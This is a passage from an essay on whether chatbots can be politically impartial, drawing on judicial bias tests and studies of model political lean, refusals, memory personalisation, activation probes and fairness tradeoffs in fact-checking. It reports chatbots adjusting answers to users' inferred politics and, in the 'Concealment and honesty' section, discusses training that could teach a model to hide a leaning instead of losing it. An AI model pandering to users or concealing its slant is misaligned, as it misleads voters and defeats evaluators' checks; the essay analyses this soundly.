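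The case concerned an auditor, John Magill, who had investigated Westminster City Council for selling council homes in marginal wards to win votes for the Conservatives. Magill announced his provisional findings at a press conference, and the council's former leader, Shirley Porter, argued that this made him look biased. Lord Hope, who formulated the test, thought the press conference was self-promotion and that Magill should not have held it. But he did not think the observer would infer a real possibility of bias from it.

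The American equivalent, the federal statute 28 U.S.C. 455(a), requires judges to withdraw from any proceeding in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), a judge had decided a dispute about a hospital while he was a trustee of a university that stood to gain from the outcome. He had forgotten about the university's interest, so it could hardly have influenced him, but the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that set his judgment aside. He failed the statute's test even though he was impartial in Gert's sense with respect to that interest.

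Under both tests, the observer looks for a reason other than the evidence why the judge might favour a party, such as a friendship or a shareholding. Neither test depends on whether the observer can tell which side the judge is on. By the end of a trial, everyone in the room may know that the judge believes the plaintiff, but the Supreme Court held in *Liteky v. United States* (1994) that opinions a judge forms from the evidence in a case do not normally count as bias. The observer is also assumed to know the relevant facts about the judge's connections, and a person reading a chatbot's answers rarely has information of that kind.

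One objection is that an idealised observer makes the standard circular. We consult the observer to find out whether a speaker is impartial. But if the observer has to be fair-minded, we need to know what fairness is before we can say what the observer would think, and by then we could judge the speaker ourselves. Judges who apply the test arguably decide whether they themselves find the situation troubling, then attribute the answer to an imaginary person.

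A partial solution is to choose observers by features that anyone can check without a theory of fairness, such as having no stake in the dispute, knowing the subject well and having read both sides' arguments. The better-informed neutral students in the Beirut study come close to this description. Knowledge alone would be a poor criterion, since the partisans who knew most were furthest apart. But observers chosen this way can still be wrong. They may share an assumption so common in their society that none of them notices it, which was the worry about the neutral students.

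Courts have a different reply, which is that they do not work from a definition of fairness at all. They compare each new case with earlier ones:

- In *Locabail* (2000), the English Court of Appeal said that a judge's religion, ethnic origin or sex could not be grounds for an objection, and that past political associations ordinarily could not be either. Personal friendship or animosity between the judge and someone involved in the case might be.
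- In *Lawal v Northern Spirit* (2003), the House of Lords objected to barristers appearing before lay members of a tribunal with whom they had previously sat as part-time judges.
- In *Helow* (2008), a Palestinian asylum seeker challenged a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had published strongly pro-Israeli articles. The House of Lords held that membership alone would not make the observer suspect that she shared those opinions.

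The circularity does not make the test useless, because a judge who knows these decisions can say a good deal about what the observer would think of the next case, and lawyers can predict the answer and argue about it. People apply the idea of reasonable care in much the same way, without first defining it. But precedent cannot show that the early decisions were right, and if the judges who made them shared a prejudice, the observer would have it too.

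Chatbots have no comparable body of decided cases. Anthropic's aim that Claude should be "rightly seen as fair" depends on an idealised observer of this sort. For now, anyone applying that aim has to use their own idea of what a fair reader would think. People from opposing parties could start to build precedents by discussing particular answers and recording which they accept as fair, and why. They might agree more readily on whether an answer represents their own views fairly than on which side wrote it.

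### Who decides what counts as left-wing

Even a perfect observer needs a list of sides to choose from. In most American studies the sides are liberal and conservative, and someone has to decide which answers belong to each side.

In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models and found that most of them leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to how the test sorted the answers. The test counted the view that America needs authoritarianism as right-wing, so rejecting that view moved a chatbot's score to the left, as it would have for many conservatives.

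The labels also change over time. The post points out that before Donald Trump's presidency most Republicans were happy to cite evidence that tariffs do harm, whereas the test treated scepticism about tariffs as a left-wing position. The same answer about tariffs could therefore have been assigned to a different side fifteen years ago.

### Switzerland: two tests, two results

A model's apparent side can depend on the test, even within one country. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared two ways of placing models among the six main Swiss parties. He first gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, after reading the government's official summary of each,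 and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. One of the nine, Gemini, refused so often that he left it out of the main analysis.

On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, most models were closest to parties near the centre. The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on one test did not predict its position on the other.

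Barmettler suggests that the models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that is wary of change will seem to move away from them. Part of the difference may be due to the tests, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two, or to the small sample of eight models. But these limitations could not easily explain why the models' favourite parties changed.

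Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice. An observer who wanted to know whether Grok was on the left or the right would have learned almost nothing from these votes, but one who wanted to know whether it preferred change or the status quo could have told after a handful. Progressive and conservative reformers would both have good reason to complain, although neither could say that Grok favoured the other.

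The language of the question also mattered. A model from the French company Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh. The Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers because the model refused many of the questions, but it also gave more than twice as many yes votes in Italian as in German. Observers who use different languages could therefore reasonably disagree about the same model.

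### Sweden: eight parties instead of two

A larger study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), covered Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. The researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions, on each of 107 political proposals. Each task came in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 148,302 requests. Another AI model graded the texts on a scale from exclusively in favour of the proposal to exclusively against it. The researchers then compared the models' average positions in the neutral version with those of the eight parties in parliament, using the 97 proposals on which every party had a position.

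The Social Democrats were the closest party for all six models, but never by a statistically significant margin. For Grok, they were practically tied with the Moderates, the main party of the right. Bruinsma and colleagues contrast this with the Democratic lean that Röttger and colleagues found in the United States. They suggest that political context explains the difference, since Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on matters such as taxation and welfare. The sort of answer that places a model closest to the Democrats in the United States might be hard to assign to a party in Sweden.

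The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies used different questions and models. The Swedish measure also scores every party's position on a proposal as 1 or 2 points for or against, never zero. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score zero, so its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party felt, and it would seem closest to the party that most often chose milder answers, such as "agree" rather than "completely agree", whichever side that party took. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which mainly produced balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

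The neutral requests may also have encouraged the models to support the proposals. One example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and no model mainly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Such encouragement would make parties that said yes to more proposals look closer to the models.

Overall averages can hide a clear side on particular subjects. Grok scored 1.2 on a scale from −2 to 2 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about zero. It opposed introducing a third legal gender, which the others tended to support, and it was more favourable to life sentences for teenagers. A Swede who asked Grok only about migration, crime and gender could probably tell that it leaned conservative, but this would be harder for someone who asked it about everything.

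### The centre is also a side

Chalmers University of Technology announced the Swedish results in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Bruinsma explained there that the models cannot be said to support any party and often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. However, the middle is also a political position.

Suppose one party wants a top tax rate of 30% and its rival wants 50%, and a chatbot always recommends 40%. Observers who have to choose between the two parties can only guess, so the chatbot passes the test. If they may also answer "centrist", they will identify it every time. The chatbot argues for a rate that neither the 30% voters nor the 50% voters want, and it helps a small centrist party that campaigns for 40%.

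A neutral chatbot would explain the case for each rate and recommend none. Its average score on a scale from left to right could be the same as the centrist's, and so could the average of a chatbot that argued for 30% on some days and 50% on others. To tell the three apart, a researcher has to look at the individual answers as well as the average.

A model can even score at the centre when its answers don't depend on the questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined the Political Compass, a popular online test that places people on an economic and a social axis. They asked models the questions many times, with the answer options in different orders. A model that answered at random, or always chose the first option, would then average out at the exact centre of the compass. They therefore warn against treating small models that score near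 the centre as moderates. The centre of the compass is also not the average opinion of any actual society, so a mainstream politician in one country may be well off-centre in another.

Sometimes the division that matters is between mainstream parties and other parties. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* measured how well ten models could predict the wording of party manifestos in ten languages. It ranked five party families from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable), so each family would average 2 if a model treated them all alike. Social democratic parties averaged 3.0 or more for every model, and conservative parties also averaged above 2. Nationalist and radical right parties never averaged above 0.8. In Portugal, the speeches of the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right party Chega were among the hardest to predict.

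A model can predict a party's wording well without agreeing with the party. But if its answers also favored the parties it predicts best, an observer choosing between left and right would miss much of the pattern, because on the right the model predicts conservatives well and nationalists badly. An observer choosing between established and radical parties would see it quickly.

Any substantive answer will put a chatbot on one side of some division, even if only the one between people who want a firm answer and people who don't. Whoever applies the standard therefore has to choose which divisions count. Anthropic's trait mentions only conservatives and liberals, so it would give no grounds for complaint to a Portuguese communist who finds that Claude always takes the establishment's side.

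## Partiality that an observer cannot see

Suppose a judge decides each dispute between a landlord and a tenant by tossing a coin in private. No observer, however skilled, could tell from her verdicts which side she is on, no matter how many they collected. She meets the unclassifiability standard perfectly, even though she ignores the merits of each case.

In Gert's sense this judge is impartial, like Carla, the economist who tossed a coin over the minimum wage, because neither side's gain or loss influences her. She would be a partial speaker who passes if she chose the coin to help landlords. Suppose the tenant has the better case in 70 of 100 disputes. A judge who always decided correctly would find for the tenant 70 times, but a judge who tosses a coin does so about 50 times. About 35 tenants lose cases they should have won, against about 15 landlords, so landlords win about 20 more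 cases than they should. If the judge knows this and chose the coin for that reason, the landlords' gain has influenced every verdict she gives.

Her verdicts have the same distribution as those of a judge who tosses coins out of laziness. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore zero, and an observer who sees only the verdicts can't tell the judges apart, however skilled the observer is or however many verdicts there are. With the case files, the observer could discover that the verdicts had nothing to do with the evidence, which would be reason enough to remove the judge, but the files wouldn't show why she had tossed a coin.

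### Refusals and bland answers

Some chatbots decline to answer political questions. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. Google's Gemini refused to answer any of the questions, on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs or personal preferences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the model it replaced. When one quiz asked for ratings of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or did not answer. The exception was Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

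An observer cannot infer a chatbot's side from its refusal to answer, but the refusal can still help one side. Suppose a voter asks whether the governor's claim about falling crime is true. A refusal helps the governor if the claim is false and the governor's opponent if it is true. A chatbot that refused all such questions about every politician would look even-handed, but the politicians who made the most false claims would benefit most.

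An unequal effect doesn't by itself make the policy partial in Gert's sense, because partiality depends on the reason for the policy. According to The New Republic, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 because their chatbots, asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, had put Donald Trump last. Two companies might respond to such a letter by stopping their chatbots from ranking presidents, one because it has concluded that the rankings are meaningless and the other because it is afraid of officials from Trump's party. Their users would get the same refusal, but only the second company's policy would depend on who gains from it.

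Blandness works in much the same way and is harder to notice, because the user gets an answer. If a user asks which of two candidates voted to cut hospital funding, a chatbot might reply that both have long records on health care and that voters will weigh them differently. Nobody could guess a side from that reply, but it helps the candidate who voted for the cut by leaving out who cast the vote.

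A company can also withdraw answers by changing the product. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026 Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in incognito mode and began giving only links. A list of links contains even less wording for an observer to judge, although the choice and order of the links can still favour one side.

### What an answer leaves out

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a senator's record on veterans. Of the senator's eight relevant votes, veterans' groups liked four and disliked four. The chatbot lists three votes the groups liked and one they disliked, in four true and neutrally worded sentences. The voter cannot tell from the answer that three disliked votes are missing, and if she had already known about them, she might not have needed to ask.

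Either an admirer of the senator or an impartial writer in a hurry could have written that answer. If a researcher with thousands of answers noticed that senators from one party generally come out looking better, the chatbot might be partial, or those senators might have better records. More answers from the same chatbot would leave both explanations open, so the researcher has to look at the senators' votes.

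Chatbots that search the web make such choices at several stages. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races. A model's training ends well before polling day, so any current information in its answer has to come from pages it finds and selects while answering. Searching for a senator's name with the word "scandal" will return different pages from searching for it with "record". A reader who looks only at the finished answer sees neither the search nor the pages that the model read but did not use.

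Readers can see a chatbot's citations, but these can be a poor guide to its political leaning. Miyazaki and Thompson found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. In the Brookings tests, the chatbot on Truth Social, Trump's network, cited the same handful of conservative outlets whatever the question, yet its quiz answers put it on the left in both tests.

### The Princeton audit

Omissions are even harder to notice when they depend on who is asking, because each reader sees a different text. Princeton University researchers measured this effect in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections and describe the work in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

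Between 31 October and 3 November, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. Most earlier audits had queried models through a programming interface, with no history of conversations with a real person.

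The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Memory draws on a user's earlier conversations, including details the user never asked ChatGPT to keep. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom someone in Texas should vote for if they cared most about the cost of living.

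Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Each model received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations on average towards the user's own side, so Democrats and Republicans each got answers slightly more favourable to their own party. The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates, so other products or questions may produce recommendations more often.

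The researchers also compared the gap between an answer with memory and one without to the gap between two answers without memory, because ChatGPT's answer to the same question varies each time. The first gap was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The Algorithms+Elections Project describes this as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but it shows only that memory changes the rating more than asking again does. A changed answer can be closer to neutral.

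This happened in one of the project's two examples. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug prices got an answer that the judges scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. In the other example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that the judges scored 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges scored it −3. Both answers moved towards the user's side, but only the second became more slanted.

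The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and they think the shift came from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), writing in Nieman Lab, quotes the audit's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. A user who checked the links and looked for loaded words would have found almost no sign of the shift.

The researchers say these preliminary numbers may change. Using AI judges is less of a problem here than in a survey of slant, because a judge that rated everything too far to the left would do so whether memory was on or off. The comparison may understate personalisation. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so those answers may have been personalised too.

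### Why no user would notice

The rating of a single answer reveals little about the recipient's party. As a rough calculation, suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and the answers given to Democrats and Republicans each shift by 0.10 standard deviations in opposite directions, so that the two averages are 0.20 apart. The best possible observer, given the rating of one answer, would guess the recipient's party correctly about 54% of the time.

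Users have a harder task, because they would have to distinguish their answers from the ones they would have got without memory, and these differ by only 0.10 standard deviations. Even a user who knew the usual rating of unpersonalised answers would need about 650 independent answers to judge correctly, nine times out of ten, whether memory had shifted theirs, which is more than anyone would ask for about a Senate race. Partisans also tend to see even-handed coverage as hostile, so an answer that has moved a little towards their own view may seem fair to them.

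Pooling the answers would not help here, although it makes small clues add up when a chatbot always favors the same side. If a researcher collected the chatbot's answers to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the shifts would cancel out. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the answers by who received them, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot has the records to do that. Outsiders also struggle to reconstruct what people saw, because chatbots change often and their answers are short-lived (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

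A chatbot can pick up a user's politics from the conversation as well as from memory. For *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had AI programs play people with various political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. Both chatbots adjusted their answers to suit the views they could infer.

Each voter in the audit wanted to know about the candidates, and what ChatGPT told them depended partly on the voter. In this it was like a shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat suits them. It would be odd to call this partiality towards a party, since neither party necessarily gains overall. But under Gert's definition, we have to say in which respect a speaker is impartial, and a chatbot that favours neither party across the country may still fail to be impartial in a single conversation.

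### Having no leaning and hiding one

Two chatbots could give identical answers to everything an observer asks, even if one has no political leaning and the other has one that it doesn't show. Pressing them for an answer can tell them apart. The Brookings researchers asked chatbots to choose from a list of options and repeated the request up to five times if a chatbot refused. Nearly all answered after one or two reminders, and the mainstream chatbots' answers were mostly on the left. An observer who accepted the first refusal would not have seen that leaning.

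Pressing a model to answer may not reveal a leaning that was there all along. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an essay about an earlier quiz study, objects that the study was unlike real use because its prompt was so restrictive that the model never declined to give an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes chose an option but added that the choice was arbitrary and that it was answering only because the researchers insisted. If that was accurate, those answers were close to random and did not show a leaning.

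Forced answers are some evidence of a leaning, but a chatbot can lean strongly and still answer erratically. Repeating the questions should help identify arbitrary choices, which ought to vary between attempts. However, Arya, which came out furthest to the right, also gave differing responses to 42.5% of the questions. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since an earlier study, while the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

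Researchers can also look inside a model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about the text from those numbers. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models to write statements in the names of 552 American politicians. They trained probes to predict each politician's place on a liberal–conservative scale derived from votes in Congress.

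The best probes' rankings of politicians left out of training had a correlation of about 0.85 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers shuffled the politicians' scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15. The same kind of probe also ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, although it was not trained on any outlets. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative.

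The models were imitating other people, so the result shows that they represent the American political spectrum, but not where they themselves stand on it. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the models' own positions when they applied the probes to policy essays that the models wrote without imitating a politician. The readings may have indicated a conservative skew in Mistral's model. But the probes also marked a passage as liberal that only reported what supporters of immigration argue. Such a probe seems to detect which side's argument is being presented, whether or not the writer endorses it, and would give a liberal or conservative reading on any balanced essay that set out one side's case before the other's.

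Tam's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, suggest that a leaning could affect answers that don't seem political. When Tam pushed the model's activations to the left, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle as places to move to. After a push to the right, it recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and noted how affordable they are. Neither push changed its advice about cars or home energy. The pushes were artificial, so the results don't show how Llama behaves in ordinary use. But an observer who tested a chatbot only on abortion and taxes would miss an effect like this.

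### Traits that survive removal

A developer that suspects a hidden leaning might try to remove it from the model. Researchers found early that it is hard to confirm such a removal has worked. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets from its own numerical summary of each one. The tweets came from an existing collection whose compilers had estimated each writer's race from location and wording. The summaries also contained clues to race, because a classifier that saw only the summaries predicted the estimated race correctly 64.5% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since there were equal numbers of black and white writers.

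Elazar and Goldberg then used adversarial training to hide the trait from a guesser. The guesser's accuracy fell to 49%, so the trait seemed to be gone. But a new guesser of the same design, trained on the finished summaries, was right 56% of the time. A new guesser reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In three similar experiments, on race, gender and age, new guessers scored between 57% and 63%. Training against larger guessers, or several at once, removed more of the trait but never all of it.

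The network had presumably learned to defeat that particular opponent during training, without erasing everything another opponent could use. A chatbot trained against a panel of readers might likewise lose the cues those readers rely on while keeping others. The panel would then be especially unsuited to certify the result. New observers would have to study the finished chatbot's answers before guessing which side it was on.

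More recent work on large language models ran into a similar problem. Tam removed the partisan direction from Llama's activations at one layer and had the model complete political sentences. The completions described Bernie Sanders in neutral terms, but they still included the conservative view that Medicare for All is a step back for patient care and the liberal view that repealing Obamacare would lead to a public health crisis. The remaining bias therefore did not simply favor one side.

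Tam suggests that the remaining bias may be spread throughout the model, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what was removed from an earlier one. The second suggestion is consistent with *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, in which Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that analyses along a single political axis can confuse different concepts. For example, a developer who removed the left–right direction might leave a preference for established parties untouched.

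### Concealment and honesty

These results give some support to the objection that training a model to be unclassifiable rewards concealment. Such training rewards a model for what it writes, and a model with no leaning would write the same answers as one that hides its leaning perfectly. Both would earn the same reward, so the training does not ensure that the model has no leaning. If the model has already picked up a leaning from its training data, hiding it may be easier to learn than losing it. The developer would then have taught the model to give people a false impression of itself, and the habit might spread to other subjects.

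The first part of the charge is sound, because it follows from what the reward can detect. The claim that the habit would spread is a conjecture, since Anthropic has not reported the effect of the trait by itself, on honesty or anything else. A model can also become hard to classify without hiding anything, by learning to set out each side's arguments as well as that side's own supporters would. Finding out whether a given model has learned to do this or to hide its partiality requires studying the model, not just its reward.

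Defenders of the training can also reply that keeping an opinion to oneself is not lying. Civil servants in Britain work for governments of any party, under a code written for people with political beliefs of their own. A minister doesn't know how they vote, but knows that they probably do and that they must not let it show. This gives nobody a false belief, because everyone knows about the silence in advance. Some journalists and teachers prefer to disclose their views, but those who don't are not deceiving anyone either if their audience knows the practice.

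By this standard, a chatbot is being reticent if it says it keeps its opinions on abortion to itself, but if it says it has no opinions, it is making a claim about itself that may be wrong. Gemini told the Brookings researchers that an AI has no political beliefs. That might be true if a belief requires a mind, but it could still mislead a user who took it to mean that Gemini's answers didn't favor a side.

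The comparison with civil servants also shows the limits of the reply. Their reticence applies to their opinions, not their work. An official who left a cost estimate out of a briefing because it would embarrass the party they supported could not defend the omission by saying they had never told anyone how they voted. Similarly, Ben, the economist who withheld his finding on the minimum wage, could not have made his article any less partial by announcing that he never discusses his politics.

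Announcing a leaning also requires knowing about it. Civil servants know which party they support, but a company may not know which way its model leans, or that memory changes the model's answers about an election. A user can read that ChatGPT remembers past conversations without learning that it may describe a Senate race differently to a neighbour. A user warned specifically about this could at least turn memory off and ask again, as the Princeton researchers did.

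Anthropic has published both the trait and the constitution, under which Claude by default does not volunteer political opinions. This disclosure largely answers the charge of deception. Those opinions, if Claude has any, could still influence its answers, and checking for that requires comparing the answers with the evidence behind them or with the answers other people received.

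## When accurate statements reveal a side

An observer who checks answers against the evidence may find that a speaker who seemed to take a side was only reporting the truth. Sanger thinks, for example, that anyone who writes about measles vaccination by the standards of science will support the view that children should have the vaccine. But a text that is neutral with respect to American society can't endorse that view. It would report that a very large majority of doctors and scientists strongly advise vaccination, and that about 9% of the population thinks the vaccine is unsafe.

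A writer who follows the evidence on measles without caring who gains from the result will therefore fail the reader test, as Anna did with her article on the minimum wage. Sanger can accept this because he is testing for neutrality, which he expects only of encyclopedias, straight news and basic textbooks. Anyone who uses the test to judge whether a speaker is impartial will find it harder to accept.

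Sanger concedes that a science textbook's coverage of climate change will "appear biased" without being so, because most of the evidence in it will favour human-caused warming. He wants roughly equal space for both sides only when the topic is the political controversy. A reader of the textbook has to know something about climate science to tell whether its lean comes from the evidence or from the author's bias.

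A single statement about the measles vaccine reveals what the speaker thinks of it, but not necessarily which party the speaker supports. If 9% of each party's supporters distrusted the vaccine, calling it safe would give no clue to the speaker's party. Accurate statements do give a clue when one party's supporters are wrong about the facts more often than the other's and the speaker judges many of their claims.

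### Equal verdicts on unequal claims

Suppose a chatbot checks 100 claims by politicians from party A and 100 by politicians from party B, and flags those it considers false. If 30 of A's claims and 15 of B's are false, a chatbot that made no mistakes would flag exactly those claims. An observer who saw only each party's total might well conclude that the chatbot was on B's side. If claims from both parties were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

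To avoid giving this impression, the chatbot would have to flag the same number of claims from each party, which is called statistical parity. If it flags 15 from each, it misses at least 15 of A's false claims, and if it flags 30 from each, it wrongly flags at least 15 of B's true ones. Any number in between leads to both kinds of mistake, with at least 15 in total, and a number outside that range leads to more.

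Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of each party's claims that are false, and e_A and e_B the checker's error rates on each party's claims. Under statistical parity,

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

Only the checker's mistakes can make the share of a party's claims that it flags differ from the share that is false, so the difference cannot exceed its error rate for that party. Since the checker flags the same share of claims from both parties, its two error rates must add up to at least the gap between p_A and p_B. The error rate for at least one party is therefore no less than half the gap, or 7.5% in the example.

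This holds for any checker, human or machine, however skilled. Relaxing parity slightly doesn't help much. If the chatbot may flag 5 percentage points more of A's claims than of B's, the minimum number of mistakes falls from 15 to 10. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the rule to graded scores, such as truthfulness ratings from 0 to 10. The more the two groups' true scores differ, the larger the errors that parity requires.

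The rule adds up error rates, not mistakes, so the total number of mistakes can be small if one party makes few claims. If A makes 1,000 claims and B makes 100, a checker could make only 15 mistakes in 1,100 verdicts, all of them by wrongly flagging true claims from B.

Zhao and Gordon also measured how much parity reduces accuracy, using data from the 1994 US census. They trained a network to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. An ordinary network was wrong 15.7% of the time, and its rate of high-income predictions was 18.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. They then used adversarial training, as Madras and colleagues had, to conceal each person's sex. At the strongest setting, the gap fell to 2.8 points, but the error rate rose to 20.1%.

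At a weaker setting, however, the gap was 3.2 points and the error rate only 16.6%, so most of the concealment reduced accuracy very little. The ordinary network's error rates for men and women already added up to 27.5%, more than the 19.7-point difference between the sexes, so the rule did not require any further mistakes. A highly accurate network would have started with fewer errors and had to add more, so parity tends to reduce accuracy most for the most accurate checkers.

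A decision-maker can also satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and badly in the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats this objection from Dwork and colleagues. For instance, a checker might research A's claims thoroughly and flag 20 false ones, then flag 20 of B's claims at random, about 17 of which would be true.

### Evidence that such gaps occur

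The numbers in the example are invented, but researchers have found large differences between American partisans on social media. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study that he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from a pool of 100,000 who had shared presidential election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

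Some politicians took differences like this as proof of bias. The magazine Reason reported that JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, was one of them. Mosleh and his colleagues found that the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election. Twitter could therefore have applied a politically neutral rule against misinformation and still suspended far more of Trump's supporters.

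The study does not establish that Twitter did this, since it does not show why Twitter suspended any particular account. Mosleh accepts that the company may also have been biased. He claims that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias either way, and his co-author David Rand says this would still hold if liberals had shared more misinformation. Rand also warns that politically active Twitter users are not representative of Americans in general.

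A second study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), examined individual posts on X, formerly Twitter. It analysed 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 for Community Notes, a program in which users write short notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. The researchers inferred the party of each post's author mainly from whom the author followed, and used a language model to settle unclear cases.

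About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. Raters found 10.4% of these helpful, compared with 6.8% of the notes on posts by Democrats. Republican posts received 13,658 helpful notes and Democratic posts received 5,911, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest on the economy, where they had written 64%.

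Renault and colleagues found more posts by Democrats than by Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts on the platform, although the Republican share had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the company. They report in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) that two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

These gaps between the parties can change over time. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–18 to 11.3% in 2020–22. Among Democratic politicians, the share was below 1% in both periods. If an evaluator corrected results using a single measurement of the gap, the correction would soon be inaccurate.

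A neutral rule can also fall more heavily on the left. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) studied which messages from members of Congress were shared by more than 13 million Twitter users. A standard program for detecting toxic language rated the messages liberals shared as relatively more toxic. A platform that used such a program to hide hostile posts might well hide more of what liberals share, and liberals could then make the same complaint that conservatives make about misinformation rules.

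### Could the fact-checkers be producing the gap?

All this would mean little if the people deciding what is false were biased. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and if they look harder at one party, they will find more falsehoods there. If they also lean towards the other party, they may judge doubtful cases in its favour.

Published fact-checks are a selective sample. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that only 11% of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 29% of those by Snopes, reach a verdict of true or mostly true. Community Notes is even more lopsided, because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate. A count of each party's "false" verdicts would therefore reflect the checkers' choices as well as the politicians' honesty.

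Mosleh and his colleagues avoided part of the problem by rating news sites instead of individual claims. They took the 20 most-shared sites in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people separately rated how trustworthy the sites were. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many low-quality links. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* reports that the difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites, which is hard to explain by liberal bias among the raters.

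Rating whole sites counts a true story from an unreliable site against the person who shared it. Community Notes does not have this problem, because each note concerns one post. It also requires agreement across political lines, so a group of Democrats could not get a note displayed on their own.

Renault and colleagues considered whether the imbalance arose because Democrats wrote more of the notes. If so, they argue, many of the notes on Republican posts should have failed once raters from both sides had voted, and the imbalance should have shrunk. Instead, the share of notes that were on Republican posts rose from 60% of those proposed to 70% of those rated helpful.

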